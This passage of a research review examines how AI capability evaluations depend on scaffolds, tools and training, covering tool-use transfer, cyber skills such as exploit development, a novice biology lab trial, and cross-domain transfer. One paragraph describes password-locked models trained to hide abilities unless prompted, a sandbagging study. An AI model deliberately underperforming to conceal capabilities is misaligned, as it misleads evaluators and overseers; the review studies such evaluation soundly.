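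But a result about a system goes out of date when the scaffold changes, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study which found that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day. The system is the right thing to test before a particular release. Harding and Sharadin's boundary is better for judging what people could later do with the same network, because it treats the scaffold as a condition that testers can vary. Under their conditional analysis, a model has a capability if there is some scaffold in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries".

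### New tools

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of whether skill at tool use carries over from one tool to another. The researchers collected 16,464 real APIs in 49 categories, such as sports and finance, and had ChatGPT invent requests and find sequences of API calls that met them. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on 126,486 solved requests to produce ToolLLaMA. The table shows how many new single-tool requests ToolLLaMA completed, as judged by ChatGPT.

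| Test requests | ToolLLaMA (%) | ChatGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools | 57.0 | 54.5 |
| New tools in familiar categories | 61.0 | 65.0 |
| New tools in new categories | 62.0 | 60.5 |

ToolLLaMA did slightly better with new tools than with familiar ones, so it had apparently learned something general about how to read an API's documentation and call the API. ChatGPT's scores suggest that the three groups of requests weren't equally hard. Compared with ChatGPT, ToolLLaMA was 2.5 points ahead on familiar tools, 4 behind on new tools and 1.5 ahead on new categories, so novelty hurt its performance only slightly, if at all. Qin and colleagues made the test easier by giving each model the right APIs for the request.

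Later results are less encouraging. In *ToLeaP*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) found that a newer ToolLLaMA, trained on over 16,000 tools, still had an error rate above 25 per cent with new tools from the same source. *GOAT* (2025) reports that training on some APIs also helped with unseen ones, but less than with the APIs used in training.

In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to use some of the apps in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and held others back. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final outcome, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded at 70.8 per cent of tasks that needed only familiar apps and 61.2 per cent of those that needed a new one. This gap of about ten points may arise because the tasks with held-back apps are harder, rather than because the apps are new to the model. Four large models that had not been through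 this training had gaps of 3 to 15 points, averaging 9.4.

Comparing two training methods on the same tasks avoids this problem. When training instead rewarded the model for matching a known correct sequence of calls, it did better on familiar apps (75.6 per cent) and worse on new ones (58.3 per cent). A smaller model showed the same pattern. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned not to experiment, which saves steps with a familiar tool but is a handicap with a new one, where experimenting is necessary. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) found a related bias in a model trained only on correct example runs, which preferred tools that resembled familiar ones.

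Fang and colleagues also found that the outcome-trained network's internal activity was similar for calls to the same app, even when the calls did different things, but very different for searching a shop and searching a music service. Extra training that pulled together the activity for calls with the same function raised success to 70.0 per cent on new apps and 78.2 per cent on familiar ones. Because both improved, the grouping by app may have been a general weakness rather than a specific barrier to transfer.

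In some tests for *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated the interface more directly. They kept a tool's function the same but replaced its name with a random identifier, or changed the label for a call's inputs from "arguments" to "args". They found that a model trained on examples relied heavily on memorised names. One trained by reinforcement learning had a better grasp of what the tools did, but was poor at recognising when a task was impossible. Models trained either way performed worse when conditions changed.

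Skill with a single tool can also carry over to new subjects. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (2025), a model that learned to use a code interpreter only on mathematics problems used it effectively in other domains.

### The same model in a different scaffold

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing computational research, and in 11 of 12 on software repair. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

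*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed a public leaderboard for software repair. For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. For a fixed scaffold, the median gap between the best and worst models was 12.0 points. Choosing a scaffold therefore seemed to matter about as much as choosing a model.

Most such comparisons rely on single runs, so it is hard to separate the scaffold's effect from luck. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's average score on 15 customer-service tasks by up to 0.267, but the noise in a single trial was 0.133.

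Liu and Han therefore used reruns as a control. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software-repair tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, the same as repeating a run. With four of the models on a larger set of 447 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

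There were exceptions. One Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode on the larger set, apparently because its answers hit a length limit and OpenCode did not let it continue. A DeepSeek model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. The leaderboard's spread is probably larger because it includes a wider mix of scaffolds, some of them unfinished. Three submissions that paired the same scaffold with the same model solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks out of 500, so the developers must have been improving the scaffold between submissions.

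Models that are far apart in performance keep their order when the scaffold changes. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 came first and the lower-scoring of the two Qwen models came last in all three scaffolds, but the DeepSeek model came second in OpenCode and fourth in mini-SWE-agent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that new scaffolds roughly preserve rankings even when they change scores, and argues that a scaffold can seldom lift a weak model above a much stronger one.

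Hardy and colleagues put a number on this by estimating how well two scaffolds, chosen at random, would agree about which models are better. With a large number of tasks, their measure simplifies to

inter-scaffold reliability = *M* ÷ (*M* + *S*)

Here *M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and *S* is the variance due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds. If *M* = 3 and *S* = 1, the reliability is 0.75. A scaffold that helps every model by the same amount affects neither. The reliability estimates ran from 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 for reproducing computational research, but they are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95 per cent interval for the lowest estimate is 0.004 to 0.577.

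Even an infinite number of tasks would raise the reliability of the web-browsing benchmark's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Averaging over *n* scaffolds would help more, because it divides *S* by *n*.

### Training in one scaffold

Scaffolds matter more when a model has trained in only one of them. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested models on 500 software-repair tasks in four scaffolds. The table shows two models that their developers trained on OpenHands runs, along with the models they started from. The *T* rows give the training measure from earlier, which is the gain in the new scaffold divided by the gain in OpenHands.

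| Model | OpenHands (%) | Claude Code (%) | OpenCode (%) | mini-SWE-agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, after training | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| *T* for SWE-Lego | | 0.89 | −0.42 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, after training | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| *T* for Nebius | | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

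Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences between scaffolds, since the original models' scores are closer together. Those scores are closer in points but not always in proportion. Qwen3-32B did 3.6 times as well in its best scaffold as in its worst, compared with 2.4 times for Nebius. The *T* values are approximate, because three of the four OpenHands scores come from other groups' reports, but they suggest that how much of the gain carries over depends on both the model and the scaffold. Most of the gain carried over to Claude Code for both models. In mini-SWE-agent, SWE-Lego gained even more than in OpenHands, while Nebius gained only a quarter as much.

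SWE-Lego's performance collapsed in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so most runs contained no usable action. The same network solved 44.2 per cent of the tasks in Claude Code, so it could still fix bugs. Treating skill with each interface as a separate capability would correctly predict the failure in OpenCode, but would be misleading about what the model had learned.

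*CoTrace* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a fine-tuned model's score depended on its scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, the model solved 34.7 per cent of a set of software-repair tasks before fine-tuning on example runs and 24.7 per cent afterwards. The fine-tuned model solved 35.0 per cent in a scaffold adapted to it, and the number of runs that ended without a proposed fix fell from 155 to 64.

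### Lacking an ability or not showing it

These cases are hard to classify because a better scaffold may reveal an ability the model already has or supply part of it. Qin and colleagues raised ToolLLaMA's average success rate from 29.0 to 66.7 per cent by changing only the scaffold. The original scaffold had the model take one step after another, while the new one let it abandon a failed path and try a different one. The same change raised ChatGPT's success rate from 35.3 to 63.8 per cent. Letting ChatGPT try again in the old scaffold, at the same total cost, gave 44.5 per cent, so extra attempts account for only about a third of that gain.

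Training can also reveal an ability, which researchers have tested by deliberately hiding abilities. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the full ability without the password, and could also recover other locked abilities that the demonstrations did not cover. Reinforcement learning often worked when testers could score attempts but had no demonstrations. Fine-tuning may be less dependable for tasks that no human can demonstrate well, which is a serious limitation for testing the strongest models.

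Recovery after a few demonstrations suggests the ability was already there, but improvement after longer training is harder to interpret. Vicuna and Alpaca, two chat models related to ToolLLaMA, completed none of Qin and colleagues' requests. ToolLLaMA completed most of them after training on more than 100,000 examples. We can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from new skill and how much from learning the format of a tool call.

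### What giving or withholding a tool can settle

Success with a tool shows that the system can do the task, but the tool may have done the difficult part. A model with a calculator can multiply large numbers if it calls the calculator when needed and copies the digits correctly. A tool can even supply the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents with web access fetched the published fix in 71 per cent of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a customer-service scaffold because its instructions included examples from the benchmark.

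Failure without a tool is equally limited evidence. A model with no terminal can't break into a server by itself, but it may still be able to write the commands for a user who has one. Withholding the terminal limits what that particular system can do, but it doesn't change the core function, and anyone who obtains a copy of the network can add a terminal.

A test for a dangerous capability should include the best tools that a realistic user could provide. Testers can then remove the tools one at a time to find out what each contributes. When Liu and Han removed web access, their agents still solved between 67 and 95 per cent of the tasks in the larger set. Most of those repairs therefore didn't depend on looking up the answer during the test, although a model might have remembered a fix from its training data.

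## Do "hacking" and "help with biological weapons" each name one capability?

Hacking and making biological weapons each involve several kinds of work, though safety policies often treat each as one domain. Someone breaking into a company has to find a flaw in its software, turn the flaw into a working attack, and move from one machine to the next. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs the right facts, the right materials and practice in a laboratory. A single label per domain is enough if models get better at all the parts together. By the end of 2026 there was enough evidence to check this roughly, with more for hacking than for biology.

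### Three parts of a cyberattack

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates two skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). *Discovery* means finding a weakness in software, and *exploit development* means turning a known weakness into a way to make the software do something it shouldn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests whole *operations*. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines.

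Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and initially gave it only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds results on two public benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The table combines figures from both papers with AISI's.

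| Skill | Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Less severe crashes found in open-source software, with one run on each of about 7,000 entry points | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Exploit development | Working exploits for flaws in Firefox, from several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Exploit development | ExploitBench: full exploits for 41 known flaws | 0 | 21 |
| Exploit development | ExploitGym: exploits for 898 known flaws, using the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |
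| Operations | Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | 16 | 22 |
| Operations | Complete attacks in ten attempts | 0 | 3 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 but produced 90 times as many Firefox exploits. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that the model had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. But it could hardly ever exploit them, so in February 2026 a single score for "hacking" would have been misleading about its skill at finding flaws, exploiting them, or both.

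That doesn't make them separate capabilities, because exploitation may just be harder. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time will complete 0.6 per cent of its exploits (0.6¹⁰). At 93 per cent per step, it will complete 48 per cent. A moderate gain in one ability would then look like a new skill. Something similar happened in AISI's simulated attack, where Mythos Preview completed only six more steps on average than Opus 4.6 but finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 never finished it.

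A boundary would be better supported if the success rate on one skill stayed about the same, well away from 0 or 100 per cent, while others improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* contains a possible example. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent on long, multi-stage attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion (avoiding detection), it went from 51 to 52 per cent.

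However, evasion was only one of three categories in a set of 22 challenges. Astra never solved two of the 22, and both must have been evasion challenges, because its success rate in the other categories was 100 per cent. With so few challenges, a model that always solves some and always fails others can have a success rate that stays near 50 per cent even if its skill has improved. Evasion may well be a separate skill, but this result is weak evidence for it.

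### What Epoch's index measures

Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight-line trend to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), meaning the trend would have reached its score about 7 months later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90 per cent interval 1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Some early tests used an older checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved during training) that really was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum.

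The index mostly measures exploit development, so it is a poor measure of discovery. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for discovery that was still hard enough, so it looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded. That number was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free usage, so they were also searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

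There are some signs that it would have. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. A security start-up claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Carlini and colleagues' crash counts point the other way, but they were made with a fixed number of runs, not a fixed cost per run. It therefore remains unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

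Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in discovery is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. It can do this partly because it can write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Getting better at exploitation therefore makes a model more useful for discovery, even if it is no better at spotting suspicious code.

### From weak networks to a hardened one

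AISI tests operations on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. The 32-step attack in the table runs on a range called The Last Ones, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The range has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

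How far one group of models lags behind another also depends on whether they are tested on short tasks or long operations. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the overall lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at about four months. On The Last Ones, the lag is about seven months. The longer lag could mean that long operations require an extra ability, such as keeping to a plan, but it could also come from small weaknesses compounding over 32 steps.

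AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder range, which simulates a company with strong security controls. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly completes The Last Ones, failed every time. A good score for "multi-step operations" on a weak network would therefore have been a poor predictor of how Sol would do on a well-defended one.

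The two ranges probably require different mixes of skills. On The Last Ones, the model has to find and link together flaws that the designers planted. On Zero Energy, the models had to do original security research, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An operation against a well-defended network therefore seems to include discovery and exploit development, rather than being a third skill alongside them.

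The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats: nobody was responding to incidents, one standard Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models succeeded every time, so their success rates don't reflect this improvement.

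### Did hacking skill come from general ability?

Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, *T*, the share of a gain in one skill that carries over to another, is high from programming to hacking. In that case, a developer could not keep a model from learning to hack just by leaving hacking out of its training.

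The statement is useful evidence because Anthropic knows what it trained the model to do. But the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out incidental security training. Ordinary internet text includes security manuals and reports of old flaws, and practice at fixing bugs can involve fixing security bugs. The statement also doesn't show how much of the gain came from code, reasoning or autonomy, or whether discovery, exploitation and operations benefited equally.

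To find out, a developer would need a controlled comparison. The developer could give copies of one model different kinds of extra training, such as programming exercises unrelated to security, and test every copy on the three parts of hacking. Another copy, with no extra training, would show how much of any change was due to the training. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 can't replace this, since the two models may differ in size, data and training methods.

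Models' hacking and programming skills have improved at similar rates, which is consistent with a close connection between them. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's results. The similar rates don't establish a connection, because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity and unrelated skills can improve at the same rate.

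Mythos Preview was far above AISI's trend for cyber tasks, but including it in the software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. This suggests a bigger jump in hacking than in programming, which general improvement alone would not obviously produce. The evidence is weak, because one model can't move a trend line very far and Mythos Preview was close to the limit of what either set of tasks could measure. Most plausibly, hacking depends heavily on programming ability, but programming scores don't fully predict hacking ability.

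### A laboratory trial with novices

The user's skill can matter very little in hacking. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. In biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work. "Help with biological weapons" therefore partly describes what people can do with a model, which Harding and Sharadin distinguish from what the model can do itself.

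Written tests measure the model's own performance. By mid-2025, leading models were outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions. Astra later scored well above OpenAI's expert-based threshold for virology troubleshooting.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge leads to *uplift*, meaning that people do better with a model's help than without it. They recruited 153 people with very little lab experience, mostly undergraduates, for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet.

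All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. They then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

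The five tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use as a tool. The main measure was how many people completed all three.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
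| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all the tasks | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

(P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they had no effect. A test that also looked for harm would give values about twice as large.)

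The main result is compatible with anything from models greatly hindering participants to models greatly helping them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

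The models appeared more helpful on measures of partial progress. Participants who had them were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days earlier. The estimate of 1.42 for a typical task combines evidence from all the tasks, but Hong and colleagues chose that analysis only after seeing how few people had finished. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but it is poor evidence that they gave no help.

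### Why the models didn't help more

The result only partly supports the conclusion many people drew from it, that knowing biology and helping someone in a laboratory are different capabilities. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a novice may learn more from watching someone handle them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The results for individual tasks fit this conclusion less well. The models helped most clearly with growing cells, which was supposed to depend heavily on hands-on skill. They did badly at DNA assembly, where part of the work is analysing sequences on a computer.

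The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, and total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the estimate was very uncertain (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). Heavy use is also a poor measure of skilful use, since someone who keeps getting bad answers may ask more questions.

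Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models also contributed to the failures. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials for DNA assembly as having requested the right ones. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 succeeded, the original count had suggested that most failed at the lab work.

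According to the notebooks, 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of them also used the right method. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 12 out of 29 (41 per cent), rather than 12 out of 56 (21 per cent). If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and had been as skilled at the bench as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful workers. Even so, bad advice seems to have mattered a great deal, and so does practical skill, since 17 of the 29 still failed.

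Many of these novices made mistakes before they had an experiment to troubleshoot, which complicates OpenAI's use of troubleshooting questions as a proxy for how much a model helps novices.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the 2025 models coped much worse with badly written prompts. So it's hard to separate weak models from unskilled users. Models can be good or bad at working out what a confused beginner needs to know, and a test made of questions written by experts won't measure that ability.

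A new trial could show how much of the problem remains. If novices with 2026 models got correct advice and still failed in the lab, practical skill would be the main obstacle. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with stronger models as future work. According to METR (2026), the 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, which explains part of the delay. At that pace, developers will usually have replaced the tested models before anyone publishes the results.

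For now, most evidence about newer models comes from written and computer-based tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks are no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that theory links to real-world risks. Progress since the trial is therefore more worrying than average scores suggest, although the link to real-world risk is still theoretical.

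Some newer tests are closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because benchmarks built from published charts and images may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what the laboratory should do next. Astra met 40.8 per cent of the scoring criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent.

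The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint without noticing, while a novice wouldn't know one was needed. The model could therefore be much more useful to the biologist than to the novice, even though its score on a written test would be the same whoever used it.

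## When a model is trained on one kind of task, what else improves?

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's belief that general training made Mythos Preview good at hacking. With smaller models, researchers can run the experiment directly by training a model on task A alone and testing it on task B before and after. The training measure *T* is the gain on B divided by the gain on A.

### Ruling out other explanations

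A higher score on a task the model wasn't trained on doesn't always mean that a skill has transferred. A model fresh from pretraining often fails to put its answer where the grading program looks for it, and practice at almost any task with a fixed format can fix this. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026) describes fine-tuning six models on datasets of questions about time, some testing date arithmetic and others the meaning of time expressions. The gains stayed almost entirely within each dataset. Some apparent transfer between two datasets from the same benchmark came mainly from the models learning to answer with a multiple-choice letter, which both datasets required.

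One solution is to test B on problems for which the model already formats its answers correctly. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the original model did this on school arithmetic problems and got 83 per cent right. Reinforcement learning on finding counterexamples raised the score to 88 per cent, while fine-tuning on worked examples gave 82.

The length of training examples can also make results misleading. *Reasoning Core* (2026) reports that training on grid and board puzzles seemed to make small models worse at predicting ordinary web text, but the length of the prompts and answers explained most of this. Length did not explain why training on sudoku helped so little on BBH, the set of varied reasoning tasks, so the puzzles themselves may have been a poor match for those tasks.

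Researchers can also train a second copy of the model for just as long on something else, to measure the effect of training in general.

### From mathematics to everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only on mathematics, either by fine-tuning it on correct solutions written by a larger model or by using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows nine of their 12 tests.

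| Test | Before (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
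| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (factual reliability) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning both made the model much better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved all 12 scores, but fine-tuning made the model worse at programming, medicine and all four tests that needed little reasoning.

This is probably because fine-tuning pushes a model towards somebody else's wording, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens text the model already tends to produce. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned model filled its response with words like "wait" and "alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical solution. Across more than 20 public models, they also found that the training method predicted transfer more consistently than model size did. Similarly, in *Agent-R²* (2026), fine-tuning helped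 more with the office tasks it targeted, while reinforcement learning helped more with other tasks.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that is easy to misread. They divide each test's gain by its original score, average these fractions within a group of tests, and divide the result by the average for the mathematics tests. The planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 5.11, while the relative gains in science, programming and medicine were 0.35, 0.37 and 0.07. Planning accounts for 87 per cent of the total. One fine-tuned version has an index of 741.5 per cent for non-mathematical reasoning, although its scores fell on two of the four tests.

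All three trained versions scored between 65 and 69 per cent on planning, so the original model may have been bad at answering in the required form. Excluding the planning test, the average relative gain in non-mathematical reasoning is about 26 per cent for reinforcement learning and −1 per cent for the fine-tuned version in the table. Reinforcement learning still does better, but mathematics training helps much less than the index suggests.

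### Six domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used reinforcement learning to train models on six domains separately, with 3,000 examples from each. They ran every experiment on Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and trained until scores levelled off so that the models had time to learn the answer format.

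Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they were trained on another domain. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (predicting what a program will output without running it) only when they were trained on that same kind of task. Within mathematics and programming, training on other domains helped more with easy tests than with hard ones.

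Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned a lot of mathematics, programming and science in pretraining, and that almost any reinforcement learning could bring it out. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) later supported this by finding that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model rating the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. If training on nearly any task would have improved mathematics, a high *T* from chat to mathematics is weak evidence that the two share a special skill.

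Giving the original model many attempts is another way to tell new skill from better use of old skill. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains did better on the first try, but the original caught up when both had 64 tries at each problem. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, the trained models solved puzzles that the originals did not solve even with many tries. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 45.2 per cent, while two models of the same size that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics scored 0.5 and 1.2 per cent. The puzzles give partial credit, so scores that close to zero may partly reflect unreadable answers.

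The pattern of transfer between domains varies. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used smaller models, found that training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 points for training on mathematics. Simulation was one of the domains that had seemed to need its own data. Mathematics, the usual choice for this kind of training, was among the domains that helped others least.

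Yang and colleagues predict transfer from *gradients*. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which a small change most affects the model's loss (its error on the training objective). Let *g*_A and *g*_B be the directions that reduce the loss on A and B fastest. A small step along *g*_A reduces the loss on B in proportion to the dot product *g*_A · *g*_B, and the loss on A in proportion to *g*_A · *g*_A. Measured in loss rather than test scores, this gives

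*T* from A to B ≈ (*g*_A · *g*_B) ÷ (*g*_A · *g*_A)

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with *g*_A = (2, 1) and *g*_B = (1, −1). The dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, so *T* is 1/5 = 0.2 from A to B and 1/2 = 0.5 from B to A. If the dot product were negative, training on either task would harm the other. The formula holds only for small steps, and the gradients change as the model learns. Yang and colleagues keep re-estimating the angles between the gradients and train more on domains whose gradients point the same way as the rest. This raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a schedule based only on how fast the model was learning each domain.

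### Topic, format or method?

A domain combines a subject, a way of asking questions and a set of reasoning steps. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) separated subject from method in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. They had a language model write 2,000 problems in probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements). In each topic, half the problems used *invariants* (quantities that stay the same while everything else changes) and half used *double counting* (counting one collection in two ways and comparing the results).

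They then fine-tuned five models on one of the four groups at a time. For each group, they compared the effect of training on the same method in the other topic with that of training on the other method in the same topic. Llama-3-8B, for example, solved 0.8 per cent of the combinatorics problems with invariants before training, 25.7 per cent after training on probability with invariants, and 6.4 per cent after training on combinatorics with double counting.

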